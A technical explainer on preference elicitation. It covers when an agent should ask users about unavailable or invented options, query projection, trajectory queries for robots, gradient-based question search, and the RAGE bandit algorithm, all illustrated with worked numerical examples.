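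They illustrate this with a shop that sells four laptops. Half its customers edit video and care only about speed, and the other half travel and care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are extreme, each scoring 1 on one feature and 0.05 on the other. The other two are moderate, each scoring 0.6 on one feature and 0.5 on the other. In each pair, one laptop is better on speed and the other on battery life. A moderate laptop has an expected utility of 0.55 and an extreme one 0.525, so a shop that could recommend only one laptop would pick a moderate one. But a shortlist of the two moderate laptops has an expected utility of only 0.6, because neither suits anyone very well. A shortlist of the two extreme laptops has an expected utility of 1, because every customer finds her ideal laptop on it. The shop also learns from her choice which kind of customer she is.

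An invented laptop would fill a place on this list with something the customer couldn't buy. Viappiani and Boutilier call it "pointless" to include an infeasible option when answers are error-free. They consider this important in practice because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

The equivalence also saves computation, because the agent can look for a good shortlist without working out what it would recommend after every possible answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 options in which this cut an exact search from two weeks to two days.

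### When the agent may not show the executable options

Most reasons for asking about unavailable options, such as policies being too long to read, conflict with the assumption that the agent may show the user anything it can carry out. In the original example with two flats, the agent may not ask "A or B?", which has an EVOI of 1.2. It can still ask the user to choose between P and R, the two flats that other tenants have taken. She names R only if she values nearness and doesn't care about gardens, so the agent then recommends B. If she names P, the agent recommends A, which is a mistake if she values nearness and chose P for its garden. This question has an EVOI of 0.6, half that of "A or B?".

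The theorem is still useful here because it identifies the question the agent would ask if it could. Cohn uses that question to guide the choice among the permitted questions.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, study a case where the obstacle is time. A company that designs vehicles or tests changes to a website must run slow experiments to learn what each design achieves. If the person in charge compared only real results, the agent would learn her preferences no faster than the experiments finished. Lin and colleagues instead have her compare pairs of outcomes that no experiment has produced, and she can compare many in one sitting.

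Choosing which outcomes to invent is difficult. An agent that asks about too narrow a range may miss achievable outcomes, while too wide a range wastes questions on impossible combinations, such as a car that is better than every rival in every respect. Lin and colleagues have the agent build a statistical model of what the designs can achieve. For each question, the agent draws one plausible version of the facts from the model and asks about two outcomes that would be achievable in that version. In their simulations, the most successful strategies used information about what was achievable. An agent that has to ask about hypothetical options should probably keep them close to what it expects to be able to deliver.

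### When the agent can ask several questions

Suppose an agent is booking a holiday for a user whose favourite activity is equally likely to be skiing, hiking, surfing or sailing. A holiday with her favourite activity is worth 10 to her. The others are worth close to nothing, and the agent can't predict how she ranks them. If it asks no questions, it has a 25% chance of booking the right holiday, so the expected utility is about 2.5.

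If the agent asks "Skiing or hiking?" and the user says skiing, there is a 50% chance that skiing is her favourite. If it instead asks which pair contains her favourite, "skiing or hiking" or "surfing or sailing", each holiday in the pair she names also has a 50% chance of being her favourite. Either question raises the expected utility to about 5, so asking about pairs has no advantage, as the theorem implies.

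The difference appears with the second question. If both questions compare single holidays, the agent can find the best of three but doesn't learn whether the fourth is better. It therefore books the wrong holiday 25% of the time, and the expected utility is about 7.5. If the first question is about pairs, the second can compare the two holidays in the chosen pair and identify the best one, so the expected utility is 10.

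Cohn and colleagues prove that decision queries are no longer sufficient when the agent can ask more than once, using an example with four decisions that the user might rank in any order. They also prove that *decision-set queries*, which ask which of $k$ sets contains the user's favourite option, are sufficient. A series of $n$ questions with $k$ answers each can end in $k^n$ ways, so it is equivalent to a single question with $k^n$ answers. By the original theorem, the best question of that size asks the user to choose among $k^n$ executable options. The agent can get the same answer by splitting those options into $k$ sets, asking which set contains the favourite, and repeating this with the chosen set until one option is left.

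The agent still doesn't strictly need unavailable options, because the question about pairs mentions only holidays it can book. But people may be unable to answer such questions. For example, the first of ten two-answer questions would divide 1,024 options into two sets of 512. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that set queries would be hard to answer unless the sets matched categories that people already understood.

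An agent can use an invented option to ask about several options at once. It could ask the user to choose between a mountain holiday with both skiing and hiking and a seaside holiday with both surfing and sailing, even if no tour operator sells either. If she values a holiday as the sum of its activities, and her favourite is worth 10 while each of the others is worth almost nothing, she will choose the holiday that includes her favourite. The agent can then learn from her choice which pair contains it.

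This depends on her having one favourite that outweighs everything else. Suppose skiing is worth 10 to her, hiking 0, and surfing and sailing 6 each. She would choose the seaside holiday, because it is worth 12 in total and the alternative 10, and the agent would then ask about surfing and sailing and not about skiing.

### When the user makes mistakes

Suppose two flats differ only in that one is a minute closer to the station and the other is £10 a month cheaper. The agent thinks the two are equally likely to be the better flat for the user, and it knows that the difference in utility is 0.1 either way. Under the logistic model with $\beta=1$, she names the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%, so following her answer is barely better than choosing at random.

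Now suppose it invents a pair of flats, one of which is 30 minutes closer to the station while the other is £300 a month cheaper. If utility is a weighted sum, making every difference in features 30 times as large does the same to the difference in utility. For the real flats $x$ and $y$ and the invented flats $x'$ and $y'$,

$$u(x';w)-u(y';w)=\sum_i w_i\cdot 30\,[\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(y)]=30\,[u(x;w)-u(y;w)]$$

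The difference is now 3, and she names the better flat with probability 95.3%. She favours the same side in the real pair as in the invented one, so the agent can apply her answer directly. The question about the invented flats has an EVOI of 0.045, compared with 0.0025 for the real ones. The agent would have to ask the real question about 1,100 times and take the majority answer to get the same reliability, and her errors would have to be independent.

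So noise breaks the theorem. But 0.045 is still a small gain, and there is a limit to how large it can be. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that under the logistic model the best pair to recommend is worth at most about $0.279/\beta$ less than the best two-option question. Their proof replaces each option in the question with the executable option that the agent would recommend after that answer, so it covers questions about invented options as well. If a user had to choose between two options whose utilities differed by $0.279/\beta$, she would pick the better one only 57% of the time. (For sets of three, the limit is about $0.463/\beta$.)

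In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend this approach to searches over many designs. The agent asks about the set whose best member has the highest expected utility. This question is the best single one to ask when answers are error-free, and with noisy answers it falls short of the best by at most a constant.

A stretched pair therefore can't prevent a large mistake in a single decision. It is more useful when a small difference recurs. If an agent picks the user's train every working day and the better rule gains her 0.1 a day, it gains her 25 over 250 days. She might well notice a difference of 25 if she could compare two whole years of commuting, but in practice the agent can only ask her about one journey, where the difference is almost too small to notice.

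In an example from Viappiani and Boutilier, heavy noise in the user's answers makes extreme options better to ask about. The agent has five items with two features each and does not know the user's weights. With moderate noise, the same pair is best both as a shortlist and as a question. With very heavy noise, the best shortlist is the pair with feature values (0.35, 0.68) and (0.9, 0.2), but the best question is about the items with values (0, 0.75) and (1, 0). This more extreme pair has an expected value of information (EVOI) of 0.020, against 0.005 for the shortlist, even though one of its items has the lowest expected utility of all five. The agent could recommend all five items, so it did not need to invent any, and invented options help only when the real ones are too similar.

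Stretching also fails if the user's errors don't depend on how far apart the options are. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under the constant-noise model, the best shortlist of at most $k$ options is again the best question of that size, so invented options add nothing. Stretched pairs therefore help only if people make fewer mistakes as the difference grows. That is plausible for moderate differences, but the calculation above also assumes $\beta$ stays the same however strange the options become. A user who has never considered living so far from a station may answer less reliably than the model predicts.

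Worse, if utility is not linear, the agent can confidently recommend the wrong flat. Suppose that every £10 a month is worth 1 to the user and that saving the first minute of walking is worth 1.1, so she slightly prefers the closer of the real flats. Later minutes matter less to her, so saving 30 is worth only 25. In the invented pair, which differs by 30 minutes and £300 a month, the cheaper flat is worth 5 more, and she picks it with probability 99.3%. The agent then wrongly concludes that she prefers the cheaper real flat. Multiplying the differences by ten instead of thirty would raise her accuracy only to 73.1% even if utility were linear, but she has probably seen flats that differ by ten minutes and £100 a month, so her answer is more likely to carry over to the real pair.

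### Questions that people can answer easily

*Asking Easy Questions* (by Bıyık and colleagues) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal selects the question "4.9 or 5.1?" because a correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell those two speeds apart by watching.

A wider pair of options can split the range at the same point as a narrow one. Suppose the user's ideal speed is 6 metres per second, she loses 1 unit of utility for every metre per second away from it, and $\beta=1$. She answers "4.9 or 5.1?" correctly with probability 55%, and "2 or 8?" with probability 88%. Both questions test whether her ideal is above 5, so the robot should ask the second, even if it would never move at either speed. Because information gain accounts for noise in her answers, it favours the wider pair.

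Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 15 people who watched two simulations and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers.

The method drew its candidates from random control inputs to generate questions quickly, so people were probably comparing mostly behaviour that nobody would want from a robot. Their answers still helped it find behaviour they liked. The study supports asking easier questions, though it was small. Because both methods chose from the same kind of candidates, it didn't test whether questions about unwanted behaviour work better than questions about sensible behaviour.

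An agent can make a question easier without changing the options. In the simulations, letting the user answer "about equal" consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues also caution that their method is only as good as its model of how people make mistakes. This also applies to stretched pairs, and an agent that uses the model to justify more extreme questions is relying on it where it has probably been tested least.

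### Which reasons survive

The best reason for an agent to ask about unavailable options is that it can't ask about the available ones, or can't do so in time. This reason applies in most practical cases, and the theorem doesn't affect it. If the agent can show the user the available options and she can tell them apart, it should normally ask about those, since she may accept one of them.

A second good reason to ask about options the agent cannot carry out is that the user may answer with less noise. The user who is moving from Chicago to Boston may choose more reliably between Chicago homes because she knows what the differences between them mean. Suppose two Boston homes differ by 2 in utility, and two Chicago homes with the same features as the Boston pair differ by the same amount. If $\beta$ is 0.2 for Boston and 1 for Chicago, she picks the better home 60% of the time in Boston and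 88% of the time in Chicago. Asking about familiar homes is safer than asking about extreme options because the agent does not have to assume that her utility stays linear far outside her experience.

The case for invented options is weaker when the agent asks a series of questions. They can usefully replace set queries that the user would find hard to answer, but only if the agent can tell from the bundle she prefers which set contains her favourite.

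An agent can also gain by asking about options that may become available later. If flat C might come on to the market next week, the agent is choosing between plans such as "wait for C, and take A if it doesn't appear" and "take A now". To follow the theorem, it would ask the user to choose between complete plans, with all their probabilities and deadlines. She would probably find it much easier to say whether she would like C.

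## How does an agent choose among the questions it is allowed to ask?

If an agent has only a few questions to choose from, it can compute the expected value of information (EVOI) of each and ask the one with the highest value. With a longer list this takes too long, because the agent has to work out its best decision after every possible answer to every question. Suppose a robot needs ten seconds to plan its behaviour and can choose from 10,000 questions with two possible answers each. It would have to make 20,000 plans, which would take more than two days.

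Cohn avoids most of this planning with *query projection*. The agent first finds the question it would ask if it could ask anything. It then searches the permitted questions for the one whose answer best predicts the answer to that ideal question.

### Query projection step by step

When answers are error-free, no question with $k$ answers beats the best decision query, so the agent can limit its first search to choices among $k$ executable options. If $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of these queries, the agent finds

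$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_k}\mathrm{EVOI}(d)$$

If it may not ask $d^*$, it uses $d^*$ as a target. From the set $Q$ of askable queries it picks the one that minimises

$$H(d^*\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,H(d^*\mid r)$$

This is the *conditional entropy* of the target, the average number of bits of uncertainty the agent would still have about the user's answer to $d^*$ after hearing her answer to $q$. If it is 0, the agent can infer from her answer to the permitted question $q$ exactly how she would have answered the ideal question $d^*$.

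In the example with two flats, the target question is "A or B?", and the agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the user's answer. Asking the garden question does not reduce that uncertainty.

Asking the user to choose between P and R works better, because the agent then misjudges only a user who values both nearness and gardens. She picks P for its garden, so the agent can't tell her apart from the users who want quiet.

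| Her answer | Probability | Chance that she would choose A over B | Bits left about "A or B?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

On average, 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 bits remain. The agent therefore asks "P or R?". If she says P, it recommends A, which is worth 9.33 on average. If she says R, it recommends B, which is worth 10. The expected utility is 9.4, compared with 8.8 without a question, so the EVOI is 0.6. An agent that maximised information gain would still ask about gardens, because "P or R?" yields only 0.47 bits about her utility function.

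The choice changes when flat C comes on to the market. The target is now "A or C?", with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Asking about gardens leaves 0.36 bits and asking "P or R?" leaves 0.89, so projection switches to the garden question. This is the better choice, because the garden question now has an EVOI of 1.8, compared with 0.2 for "P or R?".

The second step requires no planning, since the agent only has to predict answers. Cohn also makes it cheaper with an identity for conditional entropy:

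$$H(d^*\mid q)=H(q\mid d^*)-H(q)+H(d^*)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so the agent can ignore it. It computes the others by updating its beliefs once for each possible answer to the target and reusing the results for every permitted question. Minimising this quantity is the same as maximising EPIG with $d^*$ as the only question in the target set. Projection derives its target from the decision, so the designer does not have to specify one, as they would with EPIG.

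Cohn offers a geometric shortcut for two-option questions when utility is a weighted sum of features. The agent subtracts the features of one option from those of the other. A minus B is 1 for quiet, −1 for nearness and 0 for a garden, while P minus R is 1, −1 and 1. If we draw these lists as arrows in three dimensions, the angle between them is about 35 degrees. The arrow for the garden question lies along the garden axis, at 90 degrees to A minus B. The agent asks the question whose arrow makes the smallest angle with A minus B. This method takes very little computation, but it does not account for which weights the agent considers likely.

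### How projection can pick a poor question

Cohn proves a limit on how much EVOI the agent loses by asking $q$ instead of its target:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(d^*)-\mathrm{EVOI}(q)\le\left(1-e^{-H(d^*\mid q)}\right)(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

Here $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest utilities that an executable option could have, and entropy is measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). In the flats example, "P or R?" leaves 0.31 nats of entropy and the utilities of A and B range from 4 to 10, so the limit on the loss is 1.6. But the target's EVOI is only 1.2, so the formula guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of that EVOI, the agent would need a question that left less than 0.03 bits of entropy. If the agent saves time by building its target one option at a time and then refining it, the limit rises by another 37% of the utility range.

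The guarantee is weak because entropy measures how well the agent can predict an answer, not how much depends on that answer. Cohn gives an example meant to show projection succeeding where a simpler method fails, but the calculation shows the opposite.

The example has three equally likely cases and four executable options, called One, Two, Three and Safe. One is worth 1 in the first case, Two is worth 2 in the second, and Three is worth 3 in the third. Each is worth −300 in the other two cases, and Safe is always worth 0. The ideal question is "Three or Safe?", but the agent may ask only "One or Safe?" or "Two or Three?".

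"One or Safe?" has an EVOI of 1/3, because there is a one-in-three chance that she names One and the agent gains 1. "Two or Three?" has an EVOI of 0. In the first case, Two and Three are both worth −300, so she picks between them at random. Whichever she names therefore has a one-in-three chance of being a disaster, so the agent stays with Safe.

"Two or Three?" leaves an average of 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the target, while "One or Safe?" leaves 0.67, so projection selects "Two or Three?" even though it is worthless. If the user answers "Two", the third case is impossible, and the agent knows that she would have chosen Safe over Three. Only the answer "Three" leaves any uncertainty. This contradicts Cohn's statement that the question always leaves a full bit of uncertainty and that projection would therefore reject it.

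The simpler method in the example asks the question that most reduces *decision entropy*, the agent's uncertainty about which executable option is best for the user. It would ask "One or Safe?", which removes 0.92 bits of decision entropy, compared with 0.67 bits for the alternative. Neither method accounts for the stakes, and in other problems the simpler method can be the one that fails.

### Tests with Boston homes

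Cohn tested projection on data about 506 suburbs of Boston, treating each suburb as a home. The agent could recommend 15 of them and ask one question comparing two homes from a separate list. It assumed the user's weight on each feature came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and represented this distribution with 300 sampled sets of weights. Each result is an average over 300 trials.

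The score was the expected value of information (EVOI) of the question the agent chose, computed from the agent's own beliefs and assuming error-free answers. A wrong prior or a careless user therefore could not lower the score. Both lists came from the same Boston data, so the tests did not include the move from Chicago that motivates the thesis.

One alternative to projection was to reduce decision entropy. Another was to pretend that the agent had to recommend one of the homes it could ask about, and to choose the best question for that problem. Cohn shows with a small example how this pretence can go wrong. The two best homes for a user differ only in that one is in a gated community, and the agent doesn't know whether she would like that. It can't show her either home, but it can show her two homes beyond her budget, one gated and one not, or two affordable homes at different distances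 from a subway stop. If it pretended it had to recommend one of these four, it would ask about the affordable pair and learn how she feels about the subway. Projection selects the expensive pair, because the agent can learn from her answer which of the two best homes she would prefer.

When Cohn drew the two lists at random and independently, projection found better questions than either alternative. The ideal question had an average EVOI of 0.9, well above the best permitted question's, so good matches for the target were evidently uncommon, but a rough match was enough. When all the askable homes came from the list of 15 that the agent could recommend, pretending worked about as well as projection, while projection's lead over the decision-entropy method grew.

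The other experiments deliberately made the problem harder. Cohn multiplied two features of every home the agent could ask about by a factor between 0 and 1. Questions then revealed less about the user's weights on those features, and at a factor of 0 they revealed nothing about them. This alone made almost no difference, because most of the homes the agent could recommend also differed in other ways.

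Cohn then added two risky homes to those the agent could recommend. One scored −20 and 10 on the two rescaled features, the other scored 10 and −20, and both scored 0 on everything else. With average weights, each was worth −10. But if the user's weights on the two features were −1 and 3, the −20 and 10 home would be worth 50. The ideal question was now always about the two risky homes. Projection still chose the permitted question that best matched it, even though the permitted questions could reveal little about the weights that mattered. When the factor was below 0.3, projection did worse than the decision-entropy method. Below 0.2 it also did worse than pretending, and at 0 it did no better than choosing a question at random.

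The mismatch in what the questions can reveal explains only part of the problem. Even at factors around 0.2 and above, where the questions did reveal something about the two weights, the best permitted question often had one unlikely answer that would lead the agent to recommend a risky home and one likely answer that changed little. Projection tended to select more evenly balanced questions, where each answer reduced the agent's uncertainty about the target somewhat, but often too little to change the recommendation. The agent recommended a risky home about a third of the time with the best questions, but only about a fifth of the time with those chosen by projection.

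In the last experiment, Cohn fixed the factor at 0.1 and varied the −20 scores. Projection did at least as well as the other shortcuts when the scores were less extreme. As they became more extreme, the ideal question became more valuable but the permitted questions became worse substitutes for it, and projection's performance fell towards that of random choice.

Cohn concludes that projection is most suitable when the permitted questions are *balanced* and *rich*. They are balanced if they include a reasonable match for whichever decision query turns out to be the target, and rich if the best of them has nearly as much EVOI as the target. Cohn presents these as guidelines rather than guarantees, and an agent can't easily tell in advance whether its questions meet them. But it can compute the EVOI of the question projection selects, which takes only $k$ more plans, and compare it with the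 target's. If the selected question is worth very little, the agent should probably try another target.

Exact projection was slow in these tests. Building the target one option at a time produced almost equally good questions, and also using angles cut the time to between 10 and 50 milliseconds. Angles were a good substitute when the lists were random, but they often did worse than random choice in the experiments with risky homes.

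### Asking about short trajectories instead of policies

The options a robot can carry out are policies, and few people could compare two complete ones. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) use projection to replace the policies with short trajectories. Their robot has a finite list of reward functions its operator might have, with a probability for each. It may ask her one question before it acts.

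It first needs a target, but it can't search through every set of policies. On a grid of 150 squares with three possible moves from each, there are about $10^{71}$ policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore build the set greedily. The robot starts with the policy that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\max\!\left(V_w^{\pi}-\max_{\pi'\in q}V_w^{\pi'},\;0\right)$$

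where $V_w^{\pi}$ is the value of $\pi$ under reward function $w$ and $q$ is the set of policies chosen so far. A new policy gets credit only under the reward functions for which it beats every policy already in the set. With two flats, the agent would start with A. Adding B helps only if the user values nearness, which has a probability of 0.2, and then it adds 6. The total credit is 1.2, and the resulting question is "A or B?".

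The robot can find each new policy without listing them all by solving an optimisation problem (a mixed integer linear program). The problem has a yes-or-no variable for each reward function, which records whether the new policy beats the old ones under that function. Solving time can grow very fast with the number of reward functions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every policy in the best set is optimal for the average of some subset of the reward functions, which lets them check the greedy method against the true optimum in small problems.

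Greedy construction has a guarantee that Zhang and colleagues take over from Viappiani and Boutilier. If the operator could have whichever policy in the set she preferred, her expected utility would be at least

$$1-\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of what the best set of $k$ policies would give her. This is 75% for two policies and 70% for three, and it approaches 63% as $k$ grows. The guarantee applies to total utility and not to the improvement from asking. With two flats, the best question gives an expected utility of 10, and 75% of that is 7.5. The agent already expects 8.8 if it asks nothing, so a question with no EVOI at all would satisfy the guarantee. It also covers only the question about policies, which the operator never hears.

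To ask a question the user can answer, the robot shows her $k$ short trajectories that all start in the same state. For each policy in the target, it picks one reward function under which that policy beats the others, works out the best behaviour for that reward function, and uses the opening moves as an option. It chooses the starting state where her answer would leave the least uncertainty about the target. The robot doesn't show the opening moves of the greedy policies themselves, because those policies are compromises between several reward functions and may look unlike anything she would want.

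The response model also differs in assuming that the operator picks the trajectory closest to what she would do herself, even if another earns more reward in the few steps shown. Without this assumption, the robot would misinterpret an operator who preferred to head for a large reward further away.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 5 by 30 squares scattered with rocks. The robot took four steps, each north, north-east or north-west. Each possible reward function gave positive rewards for a different group of rocks and −1 for all the rest. In the simplest setting, the positive rewards were all 1. In a second setting, they were 2 under half of the reward functions, and in a third, they were 5 under just one reward function. Each result comes from 40 trials.

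The greedy policy questions had nearly as much EVOI as the optimal ones and took far less time to compute. In the setting with the rocks worth 5, greedy construction also beat picking the best of 50 randomly generated sets of policies, because a random set seldom included a policy that collected those rocks.

With two trajectories per question, projection beat two earlier methods. One looks for the question that would change the robot's beliefs most, and the other looks for trajectories that are as far apart as possible. Projection's lead was larger when some rocks were worth more than others. In that case, a question that identifies the valuable rocks is much more useful than one that only rules out several reward functions.

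The difference is clearer in a simulated driving task, where the operator could be one of five kinds of driver: one who avoids other cars, one who tries to hit them, one who changes lanes just before a collision, and two careful drivers who prefer the left or the right lane. The robot benefits most from learning whether she wants to hit other cars. The method that maximises distance compares the leftmost trajectory with the rightmost, so the robot learns which lane she prefers instead. With two trajectories, projection did as well as the greedy policy question, which the operator would have found much harder to answer.

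Its advantage shrank as the number of options grew. A question with eight trajectories can separate most of ten reward functions even if the robot doesn't choose the trajectories carefully. The policy question also became harder to replace, since the robot could rarely find eight trajectories from one state that were as informative as eight policies. In the driving task, the belief-change method caught up when the robot could show more trajectories.

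Asking more questions had a similar effect. Projection was still the best method for a few questions, but with two-option questions the belief-change method became better as the number of questions approached $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of reward functions. For ten reward functions, that is between three and four questions. With that many, the robot can identify the reward function by ruling out half of the candidates each time, so it no longer needs to work out which of them matter. The case for projection is therefore strongest when the operator will answer only one or two short questions.

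Both tests used simulated operators who never made mistakes, and the robot knew exactly how they chose. Zhang and colleagues leave errors in the response model to future work. Real operators would probably find it easy to say which of two short trajectories they prefer, but they may judge by the reward in the steps shown rather than by which trajectory is closer to what they would do.

### Searching for a question without a target

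The agent could also build a permitted question greedily, adding one askable option at a time. This works for decision queries because the agent can score a set of options by the utility the user would get if she received the one she picked. Adding an option never lowers this score, and the set with the highest score is also the best question. If the agent can't give her the options it asks about, it has to score the question by EVOI, which can fall when an option is added. In the gated-community example, asking about the two expensive homes is very useful. If the agent adds an affordable home, the user will pick it every time, and the agent will learn nothing from her answer. Short trajectories aren't executable options either, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their slides that there is no limit to how far a greedily built trajectory question can fall short of the best one.

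Another approach is to search over invented options. A shop with a million items has about 500 billion pairs, too many to check. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* instead lets the features of the options vary continuously, whether or not any real item has them. EVOI then becomes a smooth function of the features, so the agent can improve a question by small steps in the direction that raises EVOI fastest, much as engineers train neural networks.

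The items in the finished question usually match nothing in the catalogue, so before asking it, the agent replaces each invented item with the real one it would recommend if the user chose the invented one. The proof of the theorem about decision queries uses the same substitution, so with error-free answers it can't lower the EVOI. Replacing each invented item with the most similar real one could ruin the question, because the two replacements might differ only in a feature that doesn't matter.

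In a test with 5,000 artificial items, this method cut average regret from 10.45 to 1 in five questions, while the main alternatives needed seven. On real data covering 1,682 films, it needed six questions to cut regret to a tenth of its starting value, while a much simpler method, which samples two possible users and asks about the favourite film of each, needed five.

The gradient method's main benefit is speed on very large catalogues. With a million books, 500 sampled utility functions and five books per question, it took about 3 seconds and greedy construction took about 18. Greedy construction was faster on a smaller problem with 200,000 books, 100 sampled utility functions and two books per question, taking 0.14 seconds while the gradient method took more than 2. The gradient method can also end with a mediocre question if it starts from a poor one. On the book data, its first questions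 had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods, until the search started from the favourites of sampled users.

The same paper extends the method to questions that don't name real items, such as "comedy or drama?". The user is meant to assume the two films are otherwise equal. The agent can only recommend a particular film, not "a comedy", so it has no real item to substitute. It searches over descriptions in which each attribute can be anywhere between absent and present, and computes at every step how the answers would improve its recommendation of real films. A penalty pushes each description towards a small, fixed number of attributes, so the question is short enough to ask.

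The test used 10,307 films with 100 tags. When questions had few options and one tag per option, the method came close to the highest possible expected value of information (EVOI). When questions had more options and several tags per option, greedy construction did better.

Lin and colleagues' agent, which asks about invented outcomes that its model suggests are achievable, also uses no target query. Such direct searches are practical when the agent can quickly find its best decision after each answer. A film recommender with linear utility only has to multiply each film's features by the average weights and pick the highest total. A robot would have to make another plan for every evaluation, so the errors from projection are much easier to justify.

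A question with high EVOI may still be hard for people to answer. One tag that the gradient method found highly informative was "predictable", and the paper acknowledges that people who like such films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way. The agent will keep choosing questions like this as long as its response model assumes that users understand every tag equally well.

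## How many questions are needed when asked and recommended options differ?

In most of the examples so far, the agent asked one or two questions and the user answered without error. If her answers are noisy, the agent may have to ask many more, and how many depends heavily on what it may ask about. Fiez and colleagues study this for a user who gives noisy scores to one option at a time, like the customer tasting affordable whiskies. They call the problem of finding her best executable option in as few questions as possible, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, the *transductive linear bandit*. (A bandit problem is one in which a program learns by choosing what to sample next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

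### An example with two features

Suppose the agent can recommend two options that are identical except that one has one more unit of feature 2. The difference in their utility is $w_2$, the user's weight on feature 2, so the agent only has to learn whether $w_2$ is positive. The noise in each score has a variance of 1.

If the agent can ask about feature 2 alone, as the option (0, 1), it averages $N$ scores and estimates $w_2$ with variance $1/N$. If it uses half its questions on feature 1, only $N/2$ scores help it estimate $w_2$, and the variance is $2/N$.

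Now suppose the agent can ask only about the options (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The user's true utilities for them are $w_1$ and $w_1+0.1w_2$, so to estimate $w_2$ the agent has to subtract the first option's average score from the second's and multiply the difference by ten. With $N/2$ questions about each option, each average has a variance of $2/N$ and the difference has a variance of $4/N$. Multiplying by ten raises the variance to $400/N$, and no other split of the questions gives a lower one. The agent would need 40,000 of these questions to learn as much as it could from 100 direct ones.

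If the only askable options are (1, 0) and (2, 0), no number of questions is enough, because the scores don't depend on $w_2$. In general, the difference between two executable options must lie in the *span* of the askable options, which means the agent can build it by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Fiez and colleagues assume that the askable options span every direction, so this problem doesn't arise in their results.

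The condition is stricter when the user chooses between options instead of scoring them. The agent can recover $w_2$ from scores for (1, 1) and (2, 1) by doubling the first and subtracting the second. But if it asks which of the two she prefers, her answer depends only on $w_1$ because feature 2 cancels.

### The fewest questions that could be enough

Let $\lambda_x$ be the share of questions that the agent spends on askable option $x$, with each option written as its list of features. The matrix

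$$M(\lambda)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{A}}\lambda_x\,x x^\top$$

summarises how well these questions cover each direction. If $x^*$ is the user's best executable option and the noise follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, Fiez and colleagues prove that any method with an error probability of at most $\delta$ must on average ask at least

$$\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{y\in\mathcal{E},\,y\neq x^*}\;\frac{(x^*-y)^\top M(\lambda)^{-1}(x^*-y)}{\left(u(x^*;w)-u(y;w)\right)^2}$$

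questions. The top of the fraction is the variance of the estimated difference between $x^*$ and a rival $y$, multiplied by the number of questions. In the example it is 1, 2 or 400. It depends on the features in which the two options differ and on how well the questions cover those features. The bottom is the square of the gap in utility, so a rival half as far behind takes four times as many questions to rule out. The maximum picks out the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing up the questions. The logarithm is the price of confidence, which is about 2.1 for $\delta=0.05$.

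If $w_2$ is 0.5 in the example, the agent needs at least 9 questions when it can ask about feature 2 directly. It needs about 3,400 when it asks about (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) instead.

The formula doesn't include the utility of the askable options, so an option the user dislikes can be the best one to ask about. It doesn't include the number of executable options either. A thousand near-copies of a poor option add little to the number of questions needed, since the agent can rule them out together.

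An agent that already knew $w$ could compute the best $\lambda$ and follow it to come within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, but it would have no reason to ask questions. Fiez and colleagues show that a plan fixed in advance without knowing $w$ can multiply the number of questions needed by about the number of features.

### RAGE, round by round

Their algorithm, RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), gets round this by revising its plan as it rules options out. It starts with every executable option in the running. In round $t$ it does the following:

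1. It finds the split of questions that minimises the largest variance over all pairs of options still in the running.
2. It asks enough questions, split in this way, to make every estimated difference accurate to within a margin of $2^{-(t+2)}$ with high probability. In round 1 the margin is 1/8.
3. It fits the weights to this round's scores by least squares.
4. It drops every option whose estimated utility is at least the margin below that of another.

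The agent keeps the best option, because the error in any estimated difference is smaller than the margin. It eliminates every option that is actually worse than the best by more than twice the margin. It then halves the margin and repeats the process with the remaining options until only one is left.

If there are $n$ executable options and $\rho_t$ is the variance from step 1, the number of questions in round $t$ is

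$$N_t=8\,(2^{t+1})^2\,(1+\epsilon)\,\rho_t\,\ln\frac{n^2t^2}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$, usually 1/5, allows for the fact that the agent can't ask a fraction of a question. The factor $(2^{t+1})^2$ quadruples every round. But $\rho_t$ often falls as options drop out, because the agent can concentrate on the few features that still matter.

Fiez and colleagues prove that RAGE's total number of questions grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are large. In the two-feature example with $w_2=0.5$, RAGE finishes in one round, but that round takes about 670 direct questions, compared with a lower bound of 9. An agent that already knew the gap was 0.5, but not which option was better, could reach the same confidence with 11. RAGE also discards the answers from earlier rounds, which simplifies the proof but wastes the user's effort. An agent can save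 some questions by stopping early with an option that is nearly the best.

RAGE always found the best option in the simulations. In one simulation, the agent could ask about each feature separately. Half of the executable options had a single feature each, and the rest were near-copies of these with a little of one extra feature. The user cared only about feature 1, so the best option was only 0.005 better than its near-copy. The agent had to make sure that she didn't care about the copy's extra feature, which no executable option had alone.

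RAGE needed far fewer questions than a fixed plan that used RAGE's first split throughout, because the fixed plan rarely asks about the feature that separates the top two options. With ten features, the formulas above give that feature about 2% of the questions in the fixed plan and about 95% in the best plan.

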